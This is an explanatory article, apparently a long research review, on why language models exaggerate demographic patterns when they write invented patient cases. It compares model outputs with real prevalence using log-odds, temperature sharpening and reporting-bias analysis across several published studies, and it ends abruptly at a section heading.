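# Why language models exaggerate demographic patterns: stereotype completion, distributional collapse and real-world base rates

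## What it means for outputs to be more extreme than base rates

Large language models often write about people, such as patients in practice cases for medical students, customers in marketing exercises and characters in stories. Requests often don't specify the person's sex or ethnicity, so the model chooses. Many models choose the more common group far more often than it occurs in reality. One example is rheumatoid arthritis, a chronic inflammation of the joints. About 66% of people with the disease are women, according to a 1980 study cited in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025). *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (Zack, Lehman and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, made the patient a woman in 97% of the rheumatoid arthritis cases it wrote.

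The 66% is a base rate, the real share of a group in a defined population. GPT-4's texts are vignettes, short clinical descriptions of invented patients. Each vignette can be free of mistakes, because a woman with arthritis is an ordinary patient. The excess of women shows up only when many vignettes are counted and compared with the result of fair sampling, which would produce each kind of case as often as it occurs in the target population. GPT-4 wrote 935 arthritis cases that stated a gender, and 911 of them were women. Fair sampling would give about 617 women, with a standard deviation of √(935 × 0.66 × 0.34), or about 14.5, so about 95 in 100 batches of that size would contain between 590 and 645 women. GPT-4's count is about 20 standard deviations above the expected 617.

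Users sometimes want a prototypical case rather than a fair sample. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish prototypical cases from representative ones in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*. A textbook author who needs one prototypical arthritis patient has good reason to choose a woman. A teacher who needs 200 practice cases, or a researcher who needs artificial records to train another system, wants a representative set rather than 200 prototypes. The prompts in these experiments ask for one patient at a time, so a model could answer each one sensibly and still produce a badly skewed collection.

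### From prompt to patient

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. After "So long and thanks for", the book's example model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Real models assign probabilities to tens of thousands of candidates called tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To generate text, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and computes new probabilities for the next position. A prompt is the text that a user types in and the model continues.

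Suppose a prompt asks for an arthritis case and the text so far reads "A 52-year-old". If the model gives "woman" a probability of 0.9 and "man" 0.1, about nine in ten cases that reach this point will describe a woman. Plain random sampling reproduces the model's probabilities quite closely. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compared a model's internal probabilities for a set of answer options with the answers it gave over 100 runs. The average distance between the two distributions was 0.034, on a measure where 0 is an exact match.

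Most systems adjust the raw probabilities with a setting called temperature before drawing from them. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) describes the rule, which raises each next-token probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature below 1 favours likely words even more, a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a temperature near 0 makes the model pick the most likely word almost every time. Setting the temperature below 1 is one form of sharpening, the term for any operation that raises probabilities to a power above 1 and rescales them.

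The probabilities come from training, which has two broad phases. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers after each batch of errors. The resulting base model can continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Post-training is everything after that. Jurafsky and Martin list three stages: instruction tuning on examples of requests with good responses, preference training towards responses that people or another model rate higher, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

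Pretraining penalises a model for exaggerating the proportions in its training text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose "woman" follows a certain kind of passage 80% of the time and "man" 20%. A model that gives "woman" the probability p has an average penalty of −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p), using natural logarithms. This is smallest at p = 0.8, where it is 0.50, and rises to 0.73 at p = 0.97. The 80% comes from the text, so the penalty does not depend on the share of women among real patients. Preference training does not tie the model's proportions even to the text. It makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, whatever proportions result.

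### Where distortion can enter

The patients in a model's output can differ from those in the real population because of what happens at three stages. First, people write about some patients more than others, so the share of women among arthritis patients in text can differ from their share in clinics. Second, training produces probabilities that only approximately match the text, because few passages recur word for word and the model has to generalise from similar ones. Post-training then changes these probabilities again. Third, the sampling settings affect how probabilities become outputs, and a low temperature makes the most likely option even more likely.

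A count of finished cases measures only the total distortion. Three small distortions in the same direction can produce the same 97% as one large one, and distortions in opposite directions can cancel out. To find out which stage is responsible, researchers have to examine the stages separately, by counting patients in training text, reading out a model's probabilities, comparing a base model with its post-trained version, or varying the sampling temperature.

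### Stereotype, collapse and prevalence

Three ideas recur in explanations of the excess, and writers often run them together.

Stereotype completion means filling in an unstated attribute with the value the model most strongly associates with the context, whatever its real frequency. If a model most strongly associates "arthritis patient" with "woman", it will make the patient a woman just as readily whether women are 55% or 90% of real patients.

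Distributional collapse occurs when a model's repeated outputs concentrate on one or a few options when many should appear. A model that answered "heads" to every request for a coin toss would show complete collapse without any stereotype. Collapse can also affect one attribute but not others. Docking and colleagues generated 36,000 patient cases with two newer models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Fewer than 0.1% of the pairs they compared were near-duplicates in wording, yet both models consistently overstated the majority gender, so varied wording does not show that the patients themselves are varied.

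A model may have learned a group's real prevalence, state it correctly when asked, and still not write cases in that proportion. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt gave the proportions, 50.5% women and 49.5% men, and asked for one description of a person at a time. Over 1,000 descriptions, DeepSeek wrote 48% women. The other four models did not follow the given proportions and wrote between 97% and 100% women. The sample answer in the prompt featured a Hispanic woman, which may have tipped the choice of gender, though Llama 3.3 copied the gender but wrote no Hispanic people.

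In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave four models clinical cases that omitted the patient's sex and asked for one word, male or female. At a temperature of 0.5, all four labelled the psychiatric patients female every time. Depression and anxiety are about 1.5–2 times as common in women as in men, so women make up only 60–67% of patients. The researchers argue that a system that reflected real base rates would sometimes have answered "male". They attribute the excess of "female" answers to stereotype completion and distributional collapse "rather than prevalence learning".

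The evidence rules out fair sampling, at least for these cases, but the model may still have learned the prevalence. A doctor who knew the 2-to-1 ratio and had to guess the sex of an unseen patient would also say "female" every time, because that guess is right most often. The 100% figure also rests on few cases, since the study spread 50 cases over 44 specialties. Tsintsiper and colleagues may well be right about the cause, but distinguishing a stereotype from a best guess requires measuring the size of the excess across many conditions.

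### Measuring the excess

The simplest measure is the percentage-point gap, which is the model's share minus the real share. Docking and colleagues use it and treat anything beyond 20 points as a meaningful misrepresentation. For arthritis, the gap is +31 points. This measure is easy to read, but its maximum depends on the real share. If women are 66% of patients, the gap can reach 34 points, but if they are 90%, it cannot exceed 10, even if the model makes every patient a woman.

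For more than two groups, total variation distance combines the gaps into one number, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. For example, if three groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of patients, and a model writes them 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, the differences are 30, 15 and 15 points and the distance is 0.30. This is also the smallest fraction of the model's cases that an editor would have to reassign to match the real proportions. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no group appears in both. With two groups it equals the size of the gap, which is 0.31 for arthritis. It has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the model wrote too many women or too many men.

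Identifying collapse requires measuring how widely outputs are spread across groups. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked four models for more than 1.5 million invented workers in 41 US occupations. For each occupation they recorded the share of the most common group and the entropy, a measure of variety that for two groups runs from 0 (always the same one) to 1 (an even split). They describe two extremes: a modal generator, which returns the same group again and again, and a distributional one, which spreads its outputs over several groups, whether or not it gets the proportions right. The same entropy calculation for arthritis gives 0.92 for real patients and 0.17 for GPT-4's patients.

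Odds are better than any of these measures for comparing distortions that start from different shares. The odds of a woman are the share of women divided by the share of men, so a 66% share of women gives odds of 1.94 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds or logit, is 0 at an even split, positive when women are the majority, and equally negative when men hold the same majority. In an invented example that starts from 66%, women are 80% of arthritis patients in text, 90% in the trained model's outputs, and 97% when the temperature is low. The steps shrink in percentage points, from 14 to 10 to 7, but grow in log-odds, from 0.72 to 0.81 to 1.28. The last step, the smallest in percentage points, cuts the share of men from one in ten to one in 33.

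Across a set of diseases or occupations, a straight line then summarises the distortion:

logit(model share) = a + b × logit(real share)

The intercept a measures the shift, a uniform tilt towards one group, and the slope b measures the exaggeration. When a = 0, the outputs match reality if b = 1, exaggerate real majorities if b is above 1, and understate them if b is between 0 and 1. Psychologists fit the same kind of line to human judgements. *The bounded log-odds model of frequency and probability distortion* (2019) reports that people's distortions of probability typically take this form, and that experiments can change both the slope and the intercept. *Prefrontal mechanisms combining rewards and beliefs in human decision-making* explains that a slope above 1 gives an S-shaped curve when plotted as ordinary percentages. The curve crosses the line of perfect agreement at one point.

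Shift and exaggeration can combine in ways that a single gap would not show. Suppose the shift, a, is 0.5 in favour of women and the exaggeration, b, is 2. The model's output then matches the real share only when 38% of patients are women. It overstates women in diseases where their real share is higher and understates them where it is lower. For a disease whose patients are 45% women, the model's figure is 52%, which turns a male majority into a female one.

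The line can't be fitted directly to log-odds when a model writes the same group every time, because the log-odds are then infinite. This is common. For two of the four models that van der Linden and colleagues tested, the typical occupation had workers of only one gender. Analysts then have to fit the line to the raw counts or make a small correction. Published slopes are also not always comparable. Van der Linden and colleagues use the terms shift and exaggeration too, but their coefficients for women, between about 7 and 28, appear to come from a regression on the real share rather than its log-odds. If so, the coefficients are not values of b, but all four models still exaggerate, because a slope of 4 on that scale is as steep as b = 1 near an even split.

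### What sharpening can and cannot do

The model may have learned the true base rate, and a later step, such as sampling at a low temperature, may then exaggerate it. This simple hypothesis would explain the excess without any stereotype, and it makes precise predictions.

Sharpening with an exponent k raises the odds to the power k. For arthritis, k = 2 turns odds of 1.94 into 3.77, or 79% women, and k = 3 gives 88%. In log-odds, this is multiplication by k, which is the line above with a = 0 and b = k. An even split stays even because 1 to any power is 1. Odds above 1 stay above 1, so sharpening a true base rate can enlarge a majority toward 100% but cannot reverse it.

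Van der Linden and colleagues found reversals in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation. Women are 23% of US chefs, but all four models made them the majority, with shares between 59% and 100%. Sharpening can't explain this result, because it would push a 23% share lower.

Sharpening cannot reverse a majority when the model chooses directly between woman and man, but it can when the model chooses among names or whole descriptions. Suppose a model gives three women's names a probability of 0.2 each and one man's name 0.4, so that women have 60% in all. Squaring these probabilities leaves the women's names with 0.04 each, or 0.12 in total, and the man's name with 0.16. After rescaling, the man's name appears 57% of the time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves more generally that sharpening complete texts favours an opening that leads to one very likely continuation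 over an opening whose probability is spread over many. A reversal is therefore strong evidence against a sharpened base rate, but it does not rule out sharpening of a finer choice. For that to explain the reversal for chefs, the men would have to be spread over many more variants than the women in all four models.

### One exponent for three diseases

The hypothesis also predicts that diseases written about under the same settings should share one exponent. A disease's exponent is the model's log-odds divided by the real log-odds. The table gives the exponents for three diseases that are more common in women, which are arthritis, multiple sclerosis (damage to the insulation of nerves) and sarcoidosis (clumps of inflamed tissue in the lungs and other organs). The counts come from Zack and colleagues and the real shares from Ahsan and colleagues.

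| Disease | Women among real patients | Women in GPT-4's cases | Gap in points | Real log-odds | Model log-odds | Exponent needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 66% | 911 of 935 (97.4%) | 31.4 | 0.66 | 3.64 | 5.5 |
| Multiple sclerosis | 76% | 928 of 970 (95.7%) | 19.7 | 1.15 | 3.10 | 2.7 |
| Sarcoidosis | 64% | 835 of 1,000 (83.5%) | 19.5 | 0.58 | 1.62 | 2.8 |

An exponent of 2.75 fits both multiple sclerosis and sarcoidosis, but arthritis needs one twice as large. With an exponent of 2.75, about 130 of the 935 arthritis cases would be men, but GPT-4 wrote only 24. Chance variation in the counts does not explain the difference. If the cases are independent draws, the plausible range for the arthritis exponent is about 4.9 to 6.1, while neither of the other ranges goes much above 3.

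Adding a shift does not help much. Arthritis and sarcoidosis have almost the same real share of women, 66% and 64%, so any line of reasonable steepness would give them similar outputs. But in GPT-4's cases, the share of men is about six times as high for sarcoidosis as for arthritis, so something specific to each disease must have shaped the result.

The real shares are the weakest part of this calculation. Ahsan and colleagues took them from separate studies of separate populations, and the arthritis figure is more than forty years old. A base rate also depends on who is counted: everyone living with a disease, new diagnoses in a year, or the patients of a specialist clinic. When the real share is near 50%, a small revision to it changes the exponent a lot. If women were 75% of arthritis patients, the exponent would fall from 5.5 to 3.3, and at 79% it would match the other two.

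The 79% could also be the share of women in the texts GPT-4 learned from, or in the associations it formed, even if the real base rate is 66%. A common exponent of about 2.75 would then fit all three diseases. So if the real shares are right, the three-disease comparison rules out sharpening of *population* base rates as the whole explanation, but GPT-4 may still be sharpening learned proportions that already differed from the real ones, by a different amount for each disease.

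## Patient cases written by language models compared with real prevalence

The counts for arthritis, multiple sclerosis and sarcoidosis come from a larger experiment by Zack and colleagues, and several later studies reuse its prompts, diseases or table of real demographic shares. The experiment covered 18 diagnoses. Some, such as COVID-19 and bacterial pneumonia, are about equally common across demographic groups. Multiple sclerosis and sarcoidosis have known biological links to sex or ancestry. Tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis B have real or supposed links to geography and poverty.

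The researchers wrote ten prompts in different formats, such as a one-line summary or a case report, and had GPT-4 respond to each one 100 times per disease. This produced 1,000 cases per disease and 18,000 in all. They told GPT-4 to include the patient's demographics, as doctors normally do when they present a case. They then compared each demographic group's share of the generated cases with its share of real patients, which they took from published US studies. They calculated that 1,000 cases would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 7 percentage points.

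### What GPT-4 wrote

The racial mix of patients in GPT-4's cases differed significantly from the real one for all 18 diseases, and the sex ratio differed for 16. The two exceptions were prostate cancer and pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy), which affect only one sex.

The sarcoidosis cases were even more lopsided by race than by sex. GPT-4 made the patient Black in 966 of 1,000 cases, and a Black woman in 810. Women and people of African ancestry do have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but a student who learned from these cases would rarely see the disease in a patient who was not Black.

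For diseases that affect men and women about equally, such as COVID-19 and colon cancer, GPT-4 wrote substantially more cases with male patients. Sharpening can't explain this, because it leaves an even split even. GPT-4 must also shift its cases towards men, yet it still made 97% of arthritis patients women.

GPT-4 generally wrote too few Hispanic and Asian patients, but it wrote too many in cases of hepatitis B and tuberculosis, which Zack and colleagues describe as stereotyped conditions. Exaggerating real demographic differences would produce the same pattern if these groups make up a small share of patients with most diseases and a large share of patients with those two.

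The sampling temperature was 0.7, the default on Microsoft's Azure service, which is equivalent to raising the model's probabilities to a power of about 1.4 and rescaling them. Producing the exaggeration seen for the three diseases in the earlier table would take exponents between 2.7 and 5.5. The researchers also tried temperatures from 0 to 1.0 and saw no substantial change. Since a temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unaltered, most of the exaggeration must already have been in them.

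### The same diseases with reasoning models

Docking and colleagues repeated the experiment on two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The only change to the design was that the prompts specified a US population. The table gives the median, lowest and highest percentage-point gaps across the 18 diseases.

| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
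|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| White | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |
| Women | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

GPT-4's median excess of Black patients was 15 points. The median for o3-mini was 44 points, so its excess was at least that large in nine or more of the diseases.

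The models also differ in how often they write Asian patients, and a stereotype common to all three would not produce that difference. GPT-4 wrote too many Asian patients with hepatitis B, and DeepSeek-R1 overstated the share of Asian patients by 47 points in at least one disease. o3-mini didn't overstate it in any disease, since its highest value is 0.

Both models overstated the majority gender, yet their medians for women are far below zero. Both can be true if many of the diseases have a small male majority. The largest shortfall, 47 points, can occur only where women are at least about 47% of real patients. If men are the majority in that disease, women are between 47% and 50% of real patients and at most about 3% of the model's. Sharpening would need an exponent above 40 to turn such a slight majority into a near-total one. A shift towards men, like the one in GPT-4's COVID-19 cases,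 is a much more plausible explanation.

Reasoning models may be worse than GPT-4, but this is less certain than the medians suggest. Under the 20-point threshold, GPT-4 misrepresented at least one race in 12 of the 18 diseases, o3-mini in 14 and DeepSeek-R1 in 16. The counts for gender are 12, 10 and 12. Docking and colleagues took GPT-4's figures from the 2024 paper instead of running it again alongside the newer models. They argue that naming the United States in their prompts should, if anything, have brought the newer models closer to US figures. When Zack and colleagues named the country to GPT-4, the results barely changed, so the wording probably matters little in either direction. Without a concurrent control, the evidence that the newer models are no better is stronger than the evidence that they are worse, especially for gender.

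The researchers read a random sample of 20 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces for clues to how it picked its patients. The model justified its choices with phrases such as "more prevalent in" and cited no epidemiological figures. The researchers suggest that reasoning may amplify a stereotype by bringing up the association every time. This is a reasonable guess, but the study did not test the same model with its reasoning switched off. Twenty traces are also few for 18,000 cases. Even if none of the 20 contains a figure, as many as one in seven of all the traces could.

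### Minorities that become majorities

DeepSeek-R1's largest overestimate of the share of Black patients, 81 percentage points, is hard to reconcile with a sharpened base rate. A gap that large requires a model share of at least 81% and a real share of at most 19%. The study sorts patients into five categories, including "other", so the largest category must contain at least 20% of patients. Black patients were therefore not the largest group among real patients with that disease, and sharpening the real shares would have reduced their share rather than increased it.

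The clearest reversal by sex comes from a study of three Chinese models, Qwen, Baichuan and Ernie (spelled "Erine" in the paper). In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) adapted the GPT-4 design to hypertension, diabetes and hepatitis B, and compared the generated patient cases with national surveys. They kept 8,289 of 9,000 cases, dropping those that lacked required details or described patients outside China.

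Ernie made 79.2% of its hypertension patients men, against 42.4% in reality. Any exponent above 1 would have pushed the share of men below 42.4%. Ernie also made 80.8% of its diabetes patients men (52.3% in reality) and 84.3% of its hepatitis B patients (57.8%). In log-odds, the real values for the three diseases are −0.31, 0.09 and 0.31, and Ernie's are 1.34, 1.44 and 1.68. A line fitted to these points has a shift of about 1.5 towards men and a slope of about 0.5. With that shift, a disease with equal numbers of men and women would come out about 81% male. Three points give only a rough estimate of the slope, but they show no sign of exaggeration, which would make the slope greater than 1.

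On other attributes the three models went in different directions. The table shows their hypertension cases.

| Patients with hypertension | Real share | Qwen | Ernie | Baichuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic minority | 10.3% | 20.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Low education | 79.5% | 17.8% | 90.9% | 33.3% |
| Low income | 78.5% | 43.9% | 94.8% | 73.6% |

Ernie's figures here look like exaggerated majorities. Qwen doubled the minority share and turned a large majority of patients with little schooling into a small minority. Temperature may explain some of the disagreement between the models, because Liu and colleagues left each one at its default (0.85 for Qwen, 0.70 for Ernie and 0.30 for Baichuan). A low temperature could have helped to remove minority patients from Baichuan's cases. It can't explain Qwen's results, because all three settings make a model's likely outputs even likelier, and Qwen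 made the majorities smaller.

Language models can also underrepresent the majority group in a disease where it makes up nearly all patients. Agrawal (2024), in *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology*, asked three chatbots for 100 breast cancer cases each. Men make up 0.89% of real patients. ChatGPT and Gemini each included no men, but a random sample of 100 real patients would also include none about 40% of the time. Bing Chat, which used the GPT-4 architecture, included 18. The study's comparisons by race are less useful because they rely on a figure of 21.2% for Native Americans' share of all US cancer cases, which can't be right.

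### Asking for realistic proportions

Unclear requests don't seem to be the only reason for the exaggeration, because neither of two clearer instructions that Zack and colleagues gave GPT-4 corrected it. When they asked it to consider the demographic prevalence of the disease, its proportions hardly changed. When they asked it to avoid bias, it over-represented women and Black patients in every disease, regardless of the real figures. For sarcoidosis, that instruction pushes GPT-4 in the direction of its existing error.

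Zack and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt introducing the user as a medical educator in a particular country. Naming Canada or Norway produced substantially more White patients for most diseases, although they describe Canada's population as more racially diverse than the US population. Sarcoidosis patients remained disproportionately Black and hepatitis B patients disproportionately Asian whichever country the prompt named, so for these two diseases, the disease influenced the patient's race more than the country did.

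Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, gave a firmer instruction to five newer models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the system prompt, which sets standing instructions for a model, to tell each one to assign demographics according to the benchmark distributions and to avoid stereotypes. Each model then wrote 100 cases per disease for ten of the 18 diseases. For all ten, the racial distribution in every model's cases differed significantly from the real one.

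The paper reports chi-square statistics, which measure how far counts depart from the expected ones. With five categories, sampling at the real rates would give an average of about 4. The models' averages ranged from 152 for GPT-4.1 to 211 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that assigned all 100 cases to a group with a real share of 40% would score 150.

For sarcoidosis, undoing the multiple-testing correction on the published p-values gives the same raw value for all five models, about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The models are unlikely to match so exactly unless each made all 100 patients the same race, presumably Black. The value also implies that this group makes up only about a third of real patients in the benchmark. For HIV, three of the five models share a raw value. If this reading is right, these models generated patients of only one race for some diseases, even though they were explicitly told to follow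 real proportions.

Asking a model about other groups can make it describe the stereotypical patient much less often. *Through a Glass Darkly* (Andrew and Montalbano, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 on five inherited conditions, each of which doctors traditionally associate with one ethnic group. At first, every case described a member of that group. The researchers then asked the model how common the condition is outside the group and requested new cases "given the above information". They call this self-prompting, because the model's answer becomes part of the next prompt. The share of cases describing the associated group fell to 25% for sickle cell anaemia, 20% for cystic fibrosis, 15% for Tay-Sachs disease and 0% for beta-thalassaemia. It stayed high, at 90%, only for aldehyde dehydrogenase deficiency, which impairs the breakdown of alcohol.

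These percentages rest on about 20 cases each, but the drops are too large to be chance in three of the five conditions. Most of the drops also moved the percentages further from real prevalence. For example, Andrew and Montalbano cite sickle cell disease rates of 1 in 350 among Black newborns in the US and 1 in 2,070 among newborns overall. If 15% of newborns are Black, Black children make up about 89% of those with the disease (0.15 × 2,070 ÷ 350). The original 100% was about 11 points too high, and the figure in the more varied set was about 64 points too low.

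### From the patient to the diagnosis

A patient's race or gender can also change the diagnosis a model gives. Zack and colleagues gave GPT-4 19 teaching cases written by experts and changed only the patient's race or gender. This significantly affected where GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis in seven cases. In one, a sexually active teenager with a sore throat had infectious mononucleosis. GPT-4 ranked this first for all White patients, but for only 42 of 50 Black men, 32 of 50 Hispanic men and 32 of 50 Asian men. For the rest, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first. Across the 19 cases, it recommended advanced imaging 9% less often for Black patients than for White patients. In a separate heart case, it rated a stress test as highly important for 58% of women and 71% of men. GPT-4 was not consistently more accurate for groups in which a disease is more common, which suggests that it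 was not weighing prevalence sensibly.

Results for later models depend on what researchers measure. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks*, ran 500 emergency cases through GPT-5 with 32 sociodemographic labels. The labels changed its triage, treatment and other decisions at least as much as they had changed those of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports no significant racial differences in GPT-5's accuracy on text-only cases. These findings are compatible because a model can reach the same diagnosis for two patients and still recommend different care.

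Models released in 2026 still strongly associate diseases with demographic groups. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, asked three of them to diagnose a medical image but attached no image, so the only clue was a sentence such as "I am a 32-year-old Black man". When the missing image was a chest X-ray, GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis in 77 of 100 runs for young Black men and the same number for young Black women. With no description of the patient, it named a disease in only 11% of runs, most often pneumonia. Claude Opus 4.7 usually refused to answer, but named sarcoidosis in 43% of runs for young Black men. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time.

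Vohra notes that the experiment can't separate a bias learned in training from accurate knowledge of who gets which disease, since sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans. Accurate knowledge could explain the direction of the effect, but it is a weaker explanation for the size, because sarcoidosis is rare in every group. Someone guessing from real frequencies would be right more often if they guessed a normal X-ray or a common illness such as pneumonia.

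### Whether "a case" means a typical case

The main objection to the studies of generated cases is that a request for "a case" can reasonably mean a typical case. Docking and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

*Synthetic Hospital* (2026) describes a set of artificial patient records built from exam-style questions. Its mix of diseases follows the teaching material rather than real prevalence because its makers wanted informative cases. According to *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, researchers rarely check whether sets of vignettes drawn from real patients match the demographics of a population, and sets written by experts are usually too small to cover the range of real patients.

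Teachers who use language models to write patient cases mostly don't check the patients' demographics against real prevalence. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 studies of generated teaching materials. Experts judged the output in 56 of them and often found it clinically plausible, but only three studies made the comparison with real prevalence. These are the GPT-4, Chinese-model and self-prompting studies described above. Twenty-nine of the 72 generated ten cases or fewer. Even fair sampling would put nine or ten women in about one in ten batches of ten arthritis cases, so a reviewer who saw such a batch would have little reason to object. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) found the same problem in simulated mental-health patients, where 28,800 responses from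 four models were individually convincing but together resembled no real population.

A "typical" patient can mean one from the group with the most patients or one from the group with the highest risk. If a group is 13% of the population and has three times everyone else's risk of a disease, its members are 31% of patients (0.39 ÷ 1.26), so more than two-thirds of patients come from outside the highest-risk group. Teaching cases often use patients from that group anyway, because their background is a useful clue to the diagnosis. A model that always picks the largest group will exaggerate a real majority, but if it always picks the highest-risk group, nearly all the patients it describes can come from a group that is a minority of real patients.

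With both meanings allowed, the objection accounts for the women with arthritis and multiple sclerosis, and probably for the Black patients with sarcoidosis, even if only a third of real sarcoidosis patients are Black. It fits DeepSeek-R1's traces, where a statement that a disease is more prevalent in some group is followed by the choice of a patient from that group. It also explains why telling GPT-4 to consider prevalence changed so little, because a writer who already picks the likeliest patient will pick the same one after considering prevalence.

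Choosing the typical patient for each disease does not explain why the models wrote about so many men. COVID-19 and colon cancer have no typical sex, so this would not lead a model to favour men in both. Hypertension is a stronger counterexample, because most patients in the Chinese surveys are women, yet Ernie's cases had about four men for every woman. The typical hypertension patient in China also cannot be both poorly educated, as in Ernie's cases, and well educated, as in Qwen's. Bing Chat also wrote about men with breast cancer, who are far from typical patients.

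Xing and Gouliev's instructions to the models called for real distributions, but each request asked for only one patient. To follow the instructions, a model would have to choose at random and sometimes write a less likely patient. This may explain the models' results, which would suggest that they could not carry out the request one case at a time, rather than that they merely misread it.

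## How the text models learn from differs from the population

A model that matched its training text perfectly would still not match the population, because people choose whom to write about and what to mention. Part of the excess in generated cases could therefore come from the text. That part is hard to measure, but for sex the available counts suggest it is small.

### Reporting bias

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, call the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them reporting bias. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times. Writers described people as late about 15 times as often as on time. The United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006, yet the web text mentioned plane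 crashes more than twice as often. That is roughly 7,300 mentions per plane crash and fewer than three per motorcycle crash, although the text was not limited to American crashes or to that year.

Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons why text misrepresents how common things are. Writers leave out what they expect readers to know, so they mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two. They also write about what interests people, whether or not it is common.

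The effect on proportions is easy to state. If writers describe group A at one rate and group B at another, the odds of A in the text equal the real odds multiplied by the ratio of the two rates. In log-odds, this adds a constant:

logit(text share) = logit(real share) + log(rate for A ÷ rate for B)

When the ratio is the same for every disease, reporting bias causes only a shift, not exaggeration. It would cause exaggeration if writers favoured typical patients more strongly the more typical they were. A preference for the unexpected has the opposite effect, since a man with arthritis is slightly more remarkable than a woman with it.

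*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that models may overestimate the likelihood of unusual events because people write about them so much. But *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large ones, such as PaLM and GPT-3, overcome some of the reporting bias that earlier studies had found in smaller models. Naming a typical colour requires knowing only the most common one, though, while fair sampling also requires knowing the proportions, which are harder to recover from lopsided text.

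### Who appears in medical writing

Models probably learn little of their medicine from hospital records. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched open training corpora for shorthand from doctors' notes. The abbreviation AVSS ("afebrile, vital signs stable") appeared 10,766 times in one collection of hospital discharge notes, but they estimated that only 12 documents in Dolma, a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens, used it. Research papers were the largest source of the clinical terms they traced. The study tracked abbreviations rather than patients, but its results suggest that most patients in the training text are there because someone chose to write about them.

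Medical teaching cases usually give the patient's sex but leave out race. *Race, ethnicity, and gender representation in clinical case vignettes* (Lee, Gilliland and colleagues, 2022) compared 278 cases from the University of North Carolina with published figures for 983 older cases from the University of Minnesota. Nearly all the cases at both schools gave the patient's sex, with a small majority of men. Race was missing from 77% of the North Carolina cases and 97% of the Minnesota ones. Exam questions follow the same pattern. *The impact of ethnicity information in single best answer questions* cites an audit of 3,566 questions from three medical schools in Australia and Europe, in which 94% of the questions about a patient gave the sex and 7.2% gave the ethnicity.

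When the North Carolina authors did state race, they described 22 of 65 patients (34%) as Black, in a state where 22% of the population was Black. A count that high would occur by chance only about one time in 50. In Minnesota the figure was 4 of 32 (12.5%), against 3.5% of the population, though four cases are very few. Neither comparison adjusts for some diseases being more common in Black patients.

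Writers may mention a patient's race mainly when it helps with the diagnosis, but the evidence is unclear. Two papers give conflicting accounts of an earlier analysis of practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. According to *The impact of ethnicity information in single best answer questions*, race was typically central to the diagnosis when a question mentioned it, but Lee and colleagues report that 412 of the 455 questions that mentioned race did so without clear relevance.

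Selective mention matters a great deal for the generated cases because Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to state the patient's demographics every time. Suppose a fifth of the patients with some disease are Black and the rest are White, and writers state race for half of the Black patients and a tenth of the White ones. Out of 100 write-ups, 10 describe a Black patient, 8 describe a White patient, and 82 do not mention race. A model that learned which race words follow in such texts, and then had to supply one in every case, would make 56% of its patients Black, compared with 20% of the real patients, without having made any error about the text. This may explain reversals by race, such as DeepSeek-R1's.

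This explanation works much less well for sex, because writers state sex almost every time. Any distortion there has to come from the choice of patients. According to Lee and colleagues, the original Minnesota study found too few women in cases of hypertension, heart attack and heart failure. GPT-4 similarly over-represents men in diseases that affect both sexes equally.

### Eighteen diseases in a training corpus

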